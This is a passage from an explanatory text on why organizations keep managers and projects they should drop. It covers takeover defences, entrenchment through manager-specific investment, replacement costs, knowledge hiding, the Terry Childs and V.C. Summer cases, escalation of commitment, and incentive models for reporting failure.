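Whether the weaker link is a fault depends on how much share returns reveal about a CEO's ability. Fisman and colleagues separate two personal reasons that can sway directors. Directors may be reluctant to dismiss the CEO, who may be a friend or may influence their own reappointment. They may also be reluctant to defy shareholders, whether by keeping a CEO shareholders want dismissed or by dismissing one they want to keep.

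Suppose that the directors lose 2 by dismissing the CEO and 4 by defying shareholders, and that R − C is 95. If shareholders want her gone, the board dismisses her if she is worth less than 97. If they want her to stay, it dismisses her only if she is worth less than 89. When shareholders judge ability correctly, they want her gone exactly when she is worth less than 95, and the board always makes the right decision. When they mistake luck for ability, luck determines whether the board dismisses a CEO worth between 89 and 97. A board that could ignore shareholders would dismiss CEOs worth less than 93, so its only mistake would be to keep those worth between 93 and 95.

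Shareholders may also punish directors after a dismissal. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) describes a Swiss study that measured the damage to directors' reputations by the votes shareholders withheld when the directors next stood for re-election.

To measure protection from shareholders, Fisman and colleagues counted how many of 24 takeover defences each company had. For every 2.7 more defences (one standard deviation), the change in operating return on assets in the year before a dismissal was 0.27 percentage points better. If the defences had mainly protected bad CEOs, boards with more of them would have waited for worse results before dismissing a CEO. The same difference in defences was associated with an extra improvement of more than 0.3 points in the two years after a dismissal, but that would also be expected if the defences mainly protected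 bad CEOs.

Fisman and colleagues have weaker evidence about the CEOs whom boards kept. Across all of these CEOs, the number of takeover defences had no clear relation to later performance. The relation was positive only among the third who had seemed most likely to be dismissed, and it was significant only at the 10 percent level. On a narrower index of six defences, CEOs kept by well-defended boards did worse on average, but this disadvantage roughly disappeared among those most at risk of dismissal. Fisman and colleagues accept other research showing that takeover defences are, on average, bad for companies. They claim only that defences may improve decisions about whether to dismiss a CEO.

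Coles and colleagues treat a strong link between returns and dismissal as a sign that the board is doing its job, while Fisman and colleagues point out that a board can produce such a link by dismissing unlucky CEOs. Coles and colleagues compared each company's returns with the whole market's rather than its industry's, so co-option may have prevented some dismissals that would have punished CEOs for a bad year in their industry. Their test also doesn't show whether the CEOs who kept their jobs went on to do well. *The bright side of co-opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted independent directors had a weaker link between returns and dismissal but produced more innovation, perhaps because their CEOs were freer to back projects that might fail.

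CEO pay gives some reason to doubt that co-option is mainly useful as protection against bad luck. People should accept less pay for a safer job, but Coles and colleagues found that CEO pay rose by about 7 percent, or $345,000 a year, for each standard deviation increase in co-option. They also found that pay depended no more on performance when co-option was higher.

Both studies may be right, because they measure different kinds of protection. Fisman and colleagues found the clearest benefits of takeover defences among CEOs with five or fewer years in office. Most directors on a new CEO's board were there before she arrived, so co-option is low. Takeover defences shield these directors from shareholder pressure and let them use their own judgement. As they retire and directors she has approved replace them, the same defences increasingly protect a board that is reluctant to judge her.

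## Making oneself costly to replace

Directors who owe the chief executive nothing may still keep her because replacing her would cost too much. In the first numerical example, raising C, the organization's cost of making the change, from 5 to 9 was enough to save the agent. A chief executive can use the company's own money to raise C.

### Investing in what only one manager can run

Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railway company with spare cash, whose chief executive is the best person available to run a railway. She can spend the cash on warehouses, which anyone could run, or on new track, which she would run much better than a rival. The board negotiates her pay after she has spent the money, and she gets half the difference between the company's value under her and its value under the best rival.

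| | Warehouses | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value under her, before her pay | 110 | 104 |
| Company's value under the best rival | 110 | 84 |
| Her pay | 0 | 10 |
| Left for shareholders | 110 | 94 |

If she owns 1 percent of the shares, choosing track costs her 0.16 as a shareholder and brings her 10 in pay. She would have to own more than 62.5 percent of the company to prefer warehouses. Once she has laid the track, the board is right to keep her, because shareholders have 94 if she stays and would have at most 84 if she left.

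Shareholders lose 16. Of this, 10 goes to her and 6 is lost because track is the worse project. The waste can be much larger than her gain. If track were worth only 60 under her and 50 under the rival, she would still choose it for 5 in pay, and the company would be worth 50 less. Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile bidder to step in eventually if profits fall far enough.

Shareholders can lose even when the manager picks the better project. Suppose track is worth 112 under her and 84 under the rival. She is then paid 14 and shareholders keep 98, so they would prefer the warehouses. Both sides would gain if she could bind herself to accept pay of 1, but after laying the track she would ask for 14. A board that foresees this commitment problem may turn down a good project.

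She also has a reason to spend too much on a project that is worth doing. In the model, the company's value before her pay is

ability × B(I) − cost of I,

where I is the amount invested and B(I) is the profit it brings per unit of ability. Suppose B(I) = 20√I, each unit of investment costs 1, her ability is 1 and the rival's is 0.8. The company is worth most, 100, when she invests 100. A little more investment at that point leaves its value almost unchanged, but still widens the gap between her and the rival. If she owns 5 percent of the shares and receives a tenth of the gap as pay, she invests about 190. The company's value falls to 86, and she is better off by 0.7.

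An investment protects a manager only if a successor can't easily reverse it. Specialized equipment can offer this protection because a successor may have to sell it for much less than it cost, but hiring extra staff would not work because a successor could dismiss them. A manager whose skills no longer suit the company can also have it buy a business that suits them. For example, Shleifer and Vishny describe a marketing expert who might buy a firm with well-known brands when the company needs a cost-cutter instead. They cite evidence that share prices fall when poorly performing companies announce takeover bids, which fits their theory. But managers may also make these bids because they enjoy running larger companies, and Shleifer and Vishny concede that it would be extremely difficult to reject this explanation with data.

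Personal promises can make a chief executive costly to replace, just as specialized equipment can. If customers and staff trust him rather than the company, they may leave when he does. Shleifer and Vishny mention the director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross was removed as chief executive. They use this to explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when an executive dies suddenly, even though shareholders would not have gained by firing him. Suppose a company earns 100 with him and pays him 15, leaving 85. If the board fires him, his customers follow him and the company earns 80. If he dies, most of them stay and it earns 95.

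Employees with no money to invest can instead use their working time to make themselves hard to replace. A secretary, for example, can design a filing system that nobody else understands.

### When an equally able successor costs more

Replacing a manager can be expensive even if the successor would do the job just as well. Casamatta and Guembel (2004), in *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment*, consider a manager who chooses a strategy and spends two years carrying it out. The strategy can succeed only if she is a good manager, and neither she nor the board knows whether she is. A success in either year proves she chose well, which improves her prospects with other employers. A successor would get no such credit for someone else's strategy, so the board would have to offer him a larger bonus to work as hard.

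Suppose two thirds of managers are good and a year's effort costs a manager 1. With a good strategy, effort raises the chance of success from 0 to 50 percent in the first year and from 40 to 80 percent in the second. After a failure in the first year, the strategy has an even chance of being good, so effort adds 20 percentage points to the overall chance of success. A successor therefore needs a bonus of 5 for succeeding. If the original manager's reputation would be worth 1.5 more after a success than after a second failure, she needs a bonus of only 3.5, and the board prefers to keep her.

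Before the first year, however, the board would have liked to commit to dismissing her if she failed. She would then lose the chance to earn more in the second year by failing, so a first-year bonus of 1.7 would be enough to make her work, compared with 3.5 if she expected to stay. Over both years, the board would expect to pay 2.57 in bonuses with a credible threat and 2.77 without one. But she knows the board will save money by keeping her after a failure, so she doesn't believe the threat.

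If success added more than about 1.9 to the value of the manager's reputation in this example, the board would do better to keep her than to threaten dismissal, even if it could commit to carrying out the threat. The model also assumes that a manager who chose a bad strategy is no worse than anyone else at carrying out a strategy. Casamatta and Guembel acknowledge that if she were worse, the board would have another reason to replace her. They suggest that managers may prefer long-term strategies because these make dismissal less attractive, and that shareholders may prefer short-term ones for the same reason.

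### What it costs to replace an ordinary worker

Neither model gives a figure for C. Comparing firms before and after someone leaves would be misleading, because firms choose whom to dismiss and workers often leave when a firm is in trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths. They used German social security records to identify about 34,000 firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees where a full-time worker under 65 had died. They excluded deaths of workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, and matched each firm with a similar one where nobody had died.

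After a worker died, the surviving coworkers earned about 0.7 percent, or €187, more in the following year and became slightly more likely to stay with the firm. Their pay would not have changed if firms could immediately hire someone equivalent. Firms made only 0.4 extra hires in that year for each death. Over five years, the additional pay to all the coworkers came to €4,241, about 13 percent of the dead worker's annual salary.

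These raises suggest how much firms will pay to avoid hiring. Jäger and colleagues fitted a model in which a firm can either pay more to keep its staff or pay to recruit, and estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary. The lowest estimate allows for the possibility that coworkers earned more partly because they worked longer hours. A simpler calculation divides the extra pay by the extra time coworkers stayed, and gives about €24,300 per additional year of work.

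Earlier estimates, often based on surveys of firms, typically put the cost of hiring and training a worker at about one month's pay. Jäger and colleagues think such surveys miss less visible costs, such as the time a new worker needs to learn how the firm operates. But their own estimate depends heavily on their model's assumptions. When they assumed that customers respond more strongly to prices, in line with other research on Germany, the estimate rose to 440 percent of salary. They did not adopt that version because it also implied that new workers would accept a wage of minus €63,000.

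Even at the lowest estimate, the cost of replacing them could protect many mediocre workers from dismissal. On the average salary of the workers who died, just under €32,000, that estimate comes to about €21,000. A replacement worth €5,000 a year more to the firm would have to stay for over four years to repay that, or nearly 18 years at the highest estimate. A planned dismissal may cost less than a sudden death because the firm can recruit in advance and arrange a handover, although an employee who is about to lose her job has little reason to help with one.

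Estimated replacement costs were about twice as high where few people nearby worked in the same occupation, but coworkers' raises in these places did not differ from those elsewhere by a statistically significant amount. Coworkers' pay stayed higher for longer when the worker who died had been at the firm for more than ten years. When a manager died, coworkers' pay fell, particularly in other occupations, perhaps because those coworkers were less productive without the manager. The estimates for managers are imprecise because few managers died.

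This study measures how much firms depend on workers, not whether the workers created that dependence on purpose. Losing a mechanic who refused to write anything down could hurt a firm as much as losing one who was very good at the job.

### Hiding knowledge from colleagues

Psychologists have studied intent more directly by asking employees about *knowledge hiding*, which means deliberately withholding information a colleague has asked for. For example, an employee may pretend not to understand the question, or promise an answer and never give it. *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (Škerlavaj, Černe and Batistič, 2023) combined 131 studies covering 47,348 participants and found a correlation of 0.36 between job insecurity and knowledge hiding, after correcting for unreliable questionnaires. This is consistent with people hiding knowledge to protect their jobs.

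The estimate comes from only six samples totaling 1,547 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.64. Results also varied so much across the samples that the correlation could be close to zero in some workplaces and very strong in others. Burnout (0.54) and abusive supervision (0.45) were more strongly correlated with hiding. An exhausted or badly treated employee may refuse to help a colleague without any thought of becoming irreplaceable.

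Much of this research relies on questionnaires and has the same weaknesses as the surveys on flattery. A gloomy mood could affect employees' answers about both their job security and their willingness to help colleagues. Employees who refuse to help may also become unpopular and therefore have good reason to fear dismissal. Škerlavaj and colleagues found that many researchers in the field had called for studies that follow people over time, and a few for experiments. The results may also not apply everywhere. A later review by Zhang, Takahashi and Rezwan, described in RealKM's *Knowledge withholding, hiding & hoarding* (2025), found that most of the original studies took place in Asian countries.

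A second large meta-analysis, published at almost the same time, covered 104 studies and 31,822 participants. It provides less independent confirmation than its size suggests, because both teams summarized the same young field and presumably used many of the same studies.

These correlations also don't show that hiding knowledge saves anyone's job. Škerlavaj and colleagues found that people who hid more knowledge tended to perform slightly worse (a correlation of −0.23), possibly because colleagues stop helping them in return. The agent who raised C to 9 kept her job by a single point, so she would lose it if hiding knowledge also lowered V from 90 to 88.

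### The San Francisco network passwords

Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, made himself hard to replace by being the only person with the passwords needed to administer the network that connected the city's offices, much of which he had built. In July 2008 his managers decided to move him to other work and asked for the passwords. He refused, and then gave them passwords that didn't work.

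Police arrested him a few days later. The network kept running, but nobody else could change its settings. Twelve days after the first refusal, he gave the correct passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. A jury convicted him in 2010 of denying computer services to an authorized user, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *People v. Childs* (2013).

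Childs said he was protecting the network from people who were not entitled to the passwords or competent to use them. He may have believed this, but withholding the passwords also made it difficult for the city to replace him. His position was much weaker than the railway manager's. She would still be the best person to run the track after telling a successor everything she knew, whereas he lost most of his leverage over the city when he revealed the passwords. Unlike a secretary with a confusing filing system, he had also broken the law.

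### Making people easier to replace

Boards can make it harder for a chief executive to entrench herself by limiting her budget. Shleifer and Vishny note that companies often refuse to fund every project that looks profitable, and demand returns above the actual cost of capital. This lets them see how a manager performs before they give her more to spend, but they also lose some good projects. Alternatively, a board can appoint someone whose talents suit the company's needs, for example by not hiring a railway enthusiast if the railway company ought to build warehouses.

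The simplest way to test whether an ordinary employee is hard to replace is to see what happens when they are away. American bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, and Federal Reserve guidance from 1996 adds that they should have no remote access to the bank's systems during that time. The purpose is to detect fraud, since a clerk who covers one theft with money from another account has to keep moving the money, and a colleague who takes over her work may notice that something is missing. The absence can also reveal tasks that only she knows how to do, but not those that fall outside the two weeks, such as preparing the annual accounts.

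Job rotation is meant to stop an employee from controlling the same records long enough to hide a fraud in them. It also gives several people experience of each job. It costs the bank more than compulsory leave because it repeatedly moves people away from work they do well. Rotation is least practical for specialists, who may also be the hardest to replace.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has reported smaller fraud losses and quicker detection in organizations that use compulsory leave or job rotation. However, its comparison covers only organizations that had already discovered a fraud, and those with such rules probably have better controls of other kinds. There is little evidence on whether either measure lowers the cost of replacing employees or leads employers to dismiss more of the people they should.

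Written instructions are meant to keep knowledge in the organization when an employee leaves. But the employee usually writes them, and a reader can't easily tell what she has left out. An employer can find out by asking someone else to do the job from the instructions while she is away. For passwords, it is safer to give a second person working access from the start and check it regularly. Doing so would have prevented the crisis in San Francisco.

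A named deputy can learn the parts of an employee's job that are hard to write down, but whether training one is worthwhile depends on how often the firm needs a replacement. The German firms in Jäger and colleagues' model lose about 17 percent of their workers each year. If a deputy would halve a replacement cost of €21,000, training one would be worth up to about €1,800 a year to the firm. This assumes the employee teaches the deputy properly, even though that makes her easier to dismiss. An employer could give her a reason to teach well by making it a condition of promotion, but this would matter little to her if she expected to lose her job.

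## Bad news withheld in failing projects

A project manager has little reason to report problems that would get the project cancelled, just as an employee who expects to lose her job has little reason to train her deputy. But projects also continue when everyone involved knows they are failing, because the person who could stop them doesn't want to.

Suppose a company has spent 80 on a new product that will bring in 50 once finished. The company can't recover the 80, so it should continue only if finishing costs less than 50. The engineers know that finishing will cost 60. The company should therefore cancel and lose 80, because finishing would raise the loss to 90.

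The director who approved the project would lose the equivalent of 15 in reputation by cancelling it, so she prefers to let the company lose another 10. A director who did not approve it has no such reason to continue. However, engineers who want to keep their jobs may report that finishing will cost only 45.

| Reported cost of finishing | Director who did not approve the project | Director who approved it |
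|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | Cancels | Continues |
| 45 (false) | Continues | Continues |

Honest reports don't help if the director is protecting her reputation, and a new director doesn't help if the engineers mislead her too.

### Deciders who do not want to stop

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what one has already spent or staked on it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested for it in a role-playing exercise with 240 business students. Each student played a finance chief whose company could give an extra $10 million to only one of two product programmes. Some students chose the programme themselves and wrote a short justification, while others learned that someone else had chosen it. They then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen programme had done well and the other badly, or the reverse, and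 divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave far more to a failing programme if they had chosen it themselves.

Giving money to a failing programme isn't always a mistake, since it may be the one that most needs investment. Staw's evidence is the difference between students who made the first choice and students who inherited it, because both groups saw the same results. But that difference could also be reasonable. A student who chose consumer products presumably thought they had better prospects, so he might need more bad news to change his mind than a student who had inherited the choice.

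Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether the difference exists. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the exercise with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to whichever programme was succeeding, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. Only 11 percent split the $20 million equally, so most probably gave the decision some thought. But the study left out the written justification, and people who have just defended a choice may be more reluctant to abandon it. The paper also lists earlier attempts with conflicting results, including one that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for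 Staw's result.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that compares the many proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them. Pooling studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't make up for unpublished failed experiments.

Somewhat better evidence supports the sunk-cost effect, which is people's reluctance to waste what they have already spent. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket. People's tendency to overvalue what they own accounted for only about a third of the effect.

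Studies of hypothetical decisions may exaggerate the sunk-cost effect. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the effect in imaginary scenarios but the opposite effect in a task that measured their actual behaviour.

It matters which cause is stronger, because a company can replace the director who approved a project, but her successor will still know how much the company has spent on it.

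### Staff who do not report problems

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a series of studies of why executives hear about failing projects so late. In one, Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. Sixty percent of the managers' reports were biased, and the biased reports were more than twice as likely to make the project look better than it was as to make it look worse.

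Managers can also misjudge how well a project is going. The same study suggested that pessimists write the most accurate reports because their pessimism offsets their mistakes.

Another study found that employees were less likely to report a problem if they were responsible for it, or if they thought there was still time to fix it. This reasoning can lead a manager to delay for a long time. Suppose the penalty for reporting a fault today is 10. If she waits a month, she has a 30 percent chance of fixing it quietly. If she fails, the penalty for reporting it will be 12, because she will also have to explain the delay. The average penalty from waiting is therefore 8.4, so she waits. If the penalty for reporting keeps rising by a fifth each month, she will keep waiting until her chance of fixing the fault in the next month falls below one in six.

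People may be more willing to report a problem if they can blame someone else. In one study, Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside supplier, but South Koreans were not.

Whether employees report bad news also depends on who receives it. When researchers asked members of the Project Management Institute, a professional association, whether they would expose a hypothetical failing project, trust in their supervisor had the strongest influence on their answers. People may be more willing to speak up in a questionnaire than at work, but a survey about managers' actual reports on a recent project also found more misreporting where trust was lower. Managers were also more likely to write optimistic reports if the executive in charge had more power over their careers. One interviewee said it would probably be "career suicide" to tell an executive to cancel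 a project the executive had championed for years.

Some employees do report the problem, but nobody acts. In an experiment with 60 students, the credibility of the person reporting bad news affected whether the students considered the news relevant. A follow-up study found that executives were more likely to ignore people who had no official duty to report problems. But many auditors, who do have that duty, said executives ignored them too.

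### How small biases add up

Suppose a project will finish 30 months late, and the company cancels any project that is more than 18 months late. The news passes through four levels of management, and each level cuts the reported delay by 15 percent. The reported delay falls to 25.5, 21.7, 18.4 and then 15.7 months, so the director lets the project continue, even though no manager changed the figure by more than 4.5 months.

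As with padded profits, the director can correct for softened news only if she knows how much each project's managers soften it. If she applied the same correction to an honest report of a 17-month delay, she would conclude that the project was almost 33 months late and cancel it.

Many companies report a project's status by colour, with red meaning serious trouble. If each manager has a 40 percent chance of softening a red report, as the figures from Snow and colleagues suggest, the warning has a 36 percent chance of passing unchanged through two levels of management and a 13 percent chance (0.6⁴) of passing unchanged through four. This assumes that each manager acts independently and that no one changes a softened report back to red. The study measured reports by project managers, so senior managers may soften bad news more or less often.

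### The V.C. Summer reactors

In South Carolina, the energy company SCANA and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper hired Westinghouse to build two reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station. SCANA's customers helped pay for the project through rate increases, and the company hoped for up to $2.2 billion in federal tax credits if the reactors were ready in time.

In 2015 the owners hired Bechtel, an engineering company, to assess the project. Bechtel's draft report concluded that the reactors would not be ready in time for the tax credits, but the final version left out the schedule estimate.

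In late 2016, SCANA's chief executive, Kevin Marsh, and others again learned that the project was late and the tax credits were at risk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former SCANA CEO Sentenced to Two Years for Defrauding Ratepayers*. They withheld this from regulators to keep the project going. Marsh instead "repeated positive information about the project status", in the words of a statement quoted by the Butler Eagle. The false statements allowed SCANA to obtain further rate increases and keep existing ones.

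According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct*, Jeffrey Benjamin, the Westinghouse executive who supervised the project, failed to give SCANA itself truthful information, which helped SCANA's executives deceive regulators, customers and shareholders about the schedule and costs.

The owners abandoned the reactors in 2017, the year Westinghouse went bankrupt. SCETV, the state's public broadcaster, put the investment at $9 billion, while the acting U.S. attorney called the site "an $11 billion nuclear ghost town". *First prison sentence meted out in Summer failure*, in Nuclear News, reports that about 6,000 people lost their jobs. Four executives pleaded guilty to crimes connected to the project.

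| Executive | Position | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Marsh | Chief executive, SCANA | Conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud | Two years in prison and a $5 million penalty |
| Stephen Byrne | Executive vice president, SCANA | Conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud | 15 months in prison and over $1 million |
| Jeffrey Benjamin | Senior vice president, Westinghouse | Causing SCANA to keep false records | A year and a day in prison and a $100,000 fine |
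| Carl Churchman | Project director, Westinghouse | Lying to federal investigators | Six months of home detention |

SCANA's executives could have stopped building the reactors themselves, but they needed regulators to let them keep charging customers for the work. Prosecutors emphasized the money that SCANA gained by deceiving regulators. Pride may also have played a part, since Byrne told the court that the reactors were supposed to be "the crowning achievement of my life".

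If the executives had told regulators the truth in late 2016, the project could have ended less than a year earlier. Publishing Bechtel's draft in 2015 might have saved up to two years of spending, although regulators might not have acted on it.

### Stopping projects sooner

A company can let someone who did not decide to start a project decide whether to cancel it. Most of the research behind this advice used students, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested it in a working organization and found support for it under some conditions. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) also studied whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, in experiments that built on Staw's. FORRT, a group that keeps a database of replications, classifies the results of these experiments as mixed.

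The results may be weak partly because people feel bound by what others have spent. Białek and colleagues cite research by Olivola in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A new director could similarly feel obliged to finish her predecessor's project.

A new director could also be too eager to cancel a project. Like new chief executives who take early write-downs, she can blame her predecessor for the loss. Suppose finishing the project would cost 47 and bring in 50. If blaming her predecessor is worth 5 to her, she will cancel it, although this costs the company 3. She also knows less about the project than her predecessor did, so the engineers can mislead her more easily.

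Alternatively, the original director can set stopping criteria before the project begins, when she has no past decision to defend. In the first example, she could publicly promise that the company will cancel if the cost of finishing exceeds 50. Suppose she would lose 10 in reputation by breaking that promise. If she continued, the company would lose 10 and she would lose another 10. The total of 20 is more than the 15 she would lose by cancelling, so she cancels.

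The rule fails if the engineers report that finishing will cost 49. It may even encourage them to lie, because they know which figure will save the project. At V.C. Summer, the deadline for the tax credits was a kind of stopping criterion, since missing it would have made the reactors up to $2.2 billion more expensive for their owners. The executives therefore had a strong reason to hide any forecast that the reactors would be late. They could not have hidden a missed deadline, but by then the owners would have spent even more.

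A company can get around this by setting early tests that the project's staff don't control. For example, it could end the project automatically unless an outside laboratory approves a prototype by 30 June. A manager who keeps quiet while she tries to fix a fault may then lose the project.

Fixed criteria will also end some projects that are worth finishing. If a competitor withdraws and the product will now bring in 70, the company should pay the 60. The director needs some freedom to waive the rule in such cases, but she can also use that freedom to protect her reputation. Regulators face the same problem with rules for closing banks.

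Outside review can bypass the levels of management that soften bad news. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that executives ask people at several levels about a project instead of relying on one report. In the example of the late project, an engineer might tell the director that it was 30 months behind. Since the official figure was 15.7 months, she would have reason to suspect that someone was softening the reports.

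But the review has to reach someone willing to act. In March 2013 an outside consulting firm warned of many of the problems that later affected HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. Some senior White House officials heard about the report in April, but some members of Congress said they were still being told in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and worked very badly for weeks. At V.C. Summer, the owners commissioned the outside assessment and could keep its conclusions from regulators. A regulator that commissioned its own assessment would at least receive the full report.

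Reviewers still depend on the project's staff for much of their information. In a study of American state government projects, researchers found several cases where staff responded to auditors' questions by hiding the project's true state. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or dishonest and examined them more closely, which led the staff to hide more. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests regular meetings at which project managers and auditors discuss what has gone well, to build trust. However, a meeting doesn't change what the staff stand to lose if the auditors recommend cancellation. A company could offer them new posts or pay them for reporting failure, but it would have to make sure they didn't gain by abandoning good projects.

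## Paying people to report failure and accept dismissal

A company can pay project staff to report bad news instead of hiding it, but a manager who can earn money by announcing failure has less reason to work for success.

### The price of an early warning

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models this trade-off. A company first announces what it will pay a project manager, subject to a fixed minimum. The manager then works hard or slacks, and the company can't see which. Next, he privately sees an early sign of how likely the project is to succeed and reports a forecast. The company then finishes the project or cancels it. If it cancels, no one learns whether the project would have succeeded.

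Suppose success brings a profit of 150 and failure a loss of 150, before the manager's pay. The company should then finish the project only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. The early sign can take three values.

| Chance of success | Expected profit from finishing | How often, if he works hard | How often, if he slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −120 | 10% | 50% |
| 40% | −30 | 10% | 30% |
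| 90% | 120 | 80% | 20% |

Working hard is as bad for him as losing 21, and his minimum pay is 0. If the company always finishes the project, hard work raises the overall chance of success from 35 to 77 percent. A bonus of 50 for success is then just enough to make him work hard, since hard work raises his expected pay by 0.42 × 50 = 21.

Under this policy his honest forecast costs the company nothing, because his report can't affect his bonus. The forecast may still be useful. Suppose the company can pay 20 to license a rival's technology, which will bring in 60 if its own project fails. It should buy the licence if he forecasts a 10 or 40 percent chance of success, but not if he forecasts 90 percent. Levitt and Snyder show that the company has to pay for an honest forecast if it uses the forecast in a way that affects the project's outcome.

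Cancelling the project does affect the outcome, because it ends the manager's chance of a bonus and destroys the company's only evidence of how hard he worked. Suppose the company wants to cancel whenever the chance of success is 10 or 40 percent. A manager who sees a 40 percent chance can claim it is 90 and expect a bonus of 20, so the company has to pay him 20 to report truthfully. It has to pay the same to a manager who sees a 10 percent chance, because otherwise he would claim it was 40. With these payments, a manager can expect 40 if he works hard and 25 if he slacks. The difference of 15 isn't enough to compensate him for the effort, so he slacks.

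To make him work again, the company has to raise the bonus to 70, which raises the price of an honest report to 28.

| Company's policy | Pay for success | Pay for admitting failure | Manager's average pay | Company's average profit after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 50 | – | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Cancel at 10% | 50 | 5 | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| Cancel at 10% and 40% | 70 | 28 | 56 | 40 |

A manager gets nothing if his project is finished and fails, so he always earns more by admitting that it will probably fail than by hiding this and then failing. The company does best to cancel only the worst projects. Paying him 5 for reporting a 10 percent chance of success adds nothing to his expected pay, because he could have expected 5 by keeping quiet. In Levitt and Snyder's own model, the chance of success can take any value, so acting on the forecast always adds something to his pay, but it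 adds very little if the company cancels only nearly hopeless projects.

The best policy requires the company to finish projects with a 40 percent chance of success, although it expects to lose 30 on each. This creates a commitment problem, because once the company hears an honest forecast of 40 percent, it will want to cancel. If it can't commit to finishing these projects and still insists on exact forecasts, it gets the result in the last row of the table, which is worse than not asking for forecasts.

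Levitt and Snyder suggest letting the manager decide whether to stop the project. If he gets 50 for success and slightly more than 5 for stopping, he will stop when the chance of success is 10 percent and continue when it is 40 percent, as the company wanted. The company must not ask him how likely success is. It could also move the team to a separate site with its own budget, or give the director so many projects that she has no time to interfere.

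### Severance pay for chief executives

A CEO may know better than the board whether she suits the company. Inderst and Mueller (2010), in *CEO Replacement Under Private Information*, point out that the board has to pay her more for staying than for leaving, or she would have no reason to work hard. She therefore wants to stay even if she discovers that she is badly suited to the company.

Severance pay can persuade a CEO to admit that she is unsuitable, but it costs the company more than the payment itself. In a working paper of the same title, Inderst and Müller (2009) assume that a CEO who slacks always turns out to be unsuitable and leaves with her severance pay. Suppose that she needs 10 in pay to make up for the effort of working hard, and that a hard-working CEO turns out to be unsuitable one time in five. If severance is 5, her pay for staying has to average 17.5 to make her work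 hard. If severance is 10, it has to average 22.5. Her total expected pay rises by the full 5, although a hard-working CEO collects severance only one time in five. The higher pay for staying also gives an unsuitable CEO more reason to stay.

The board can reduce this problem by paying for results that an unsuitable CEO is unlikely to achieve. Suppose a suitable CEO has a 50 percent chance of excellent results and an unsuitable one has a 10 percent chance. A salary of 20 is worth the same to both, so the unsuitable CEO would want 20 to leave. If the board instead offers a bonus of 40 for excellent results, it is worth an average of 20 to the suitable CEO but only 4 to the unsuitable one, who will leave for 4. But the bonus also gives the CEO a strong reason to inflate the results. When Inderst and Müller accounted for the possibility that a CEO might falsify results, the best contract resembled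 share options, with pay that rises steadily once profits pass a threshold.

Even then, the board keeps some CEOs it should replace, because persuading them to leave would cost too much. A legal limit on severance pay would lead the board to keep more of them. But Inderst and Müller also find that the company gains if the board can't add to the agreed severance at the last moment. A last-minute increase would get an unsuitable CEO to leave, but a CEO who expected one would have less reason to work.

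Other assumptions can reverse the result. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a model in which the CEO knows whether her project will succeed easily. Getting her to reveal this can cost so much that the board dismisses her too often.

Severance pay also raises C, so it can protect a CEO from dismissal. *Managerial turnover and entrenchment* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies with severance agreements for their CEOs rose from 20 percent in 1993 to more than 55 percent in 2007. In the first numerical example, severance of 4 would raise C from 5 to 9, enough to save the agent's job.

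Severance is worthwhile only if it brings out something the board doesn't know. Suppose the board thinks its manager is worth 94 when she is really worth 80. Without severance it keeps her, because it expects only 93 from replacing her. If severance of 4 persuades her to tell the truth, the company pays that plus the usual 5 to replace her with someone worth 100. It ends up with 91 instead of 80, a gain of 11. Vladimirov argues in *Contract Length and Severance Pay* that boards weigh the same two effects when they decide how long a contract should run. A longer contract makes dismissal more expensive, but its protection can discourage a manager from concealing information or making results look better than they are.

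### Tolerating early failure

Protection from dismissal may also encourage people to try something new. Suppose an employee has a familiar method that succeeds in half of all years. A new method has a 30 percent chance of succeeding every year and a 70 percent chance of always failing, in which case he goes back to the familiar method after one year. The company would like him to try the new method because, if it works, the company could use it for many years.

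If the employee gets a bonus of 10 for each success over two years, the familiar method earns him 10 on average and the new one 9.5, so he doesn't try the new one. If he gets nothing for a success in the first year and 20 for one in the second, the familiar method still earns him 10 on average, but the new one earns 13. Suppose the company also dismisses anyone who fails in the first year, and losing the job costs him 10. The familiar method then leaves him with 0 on average and the new one with −1, so he again avoids the new one.

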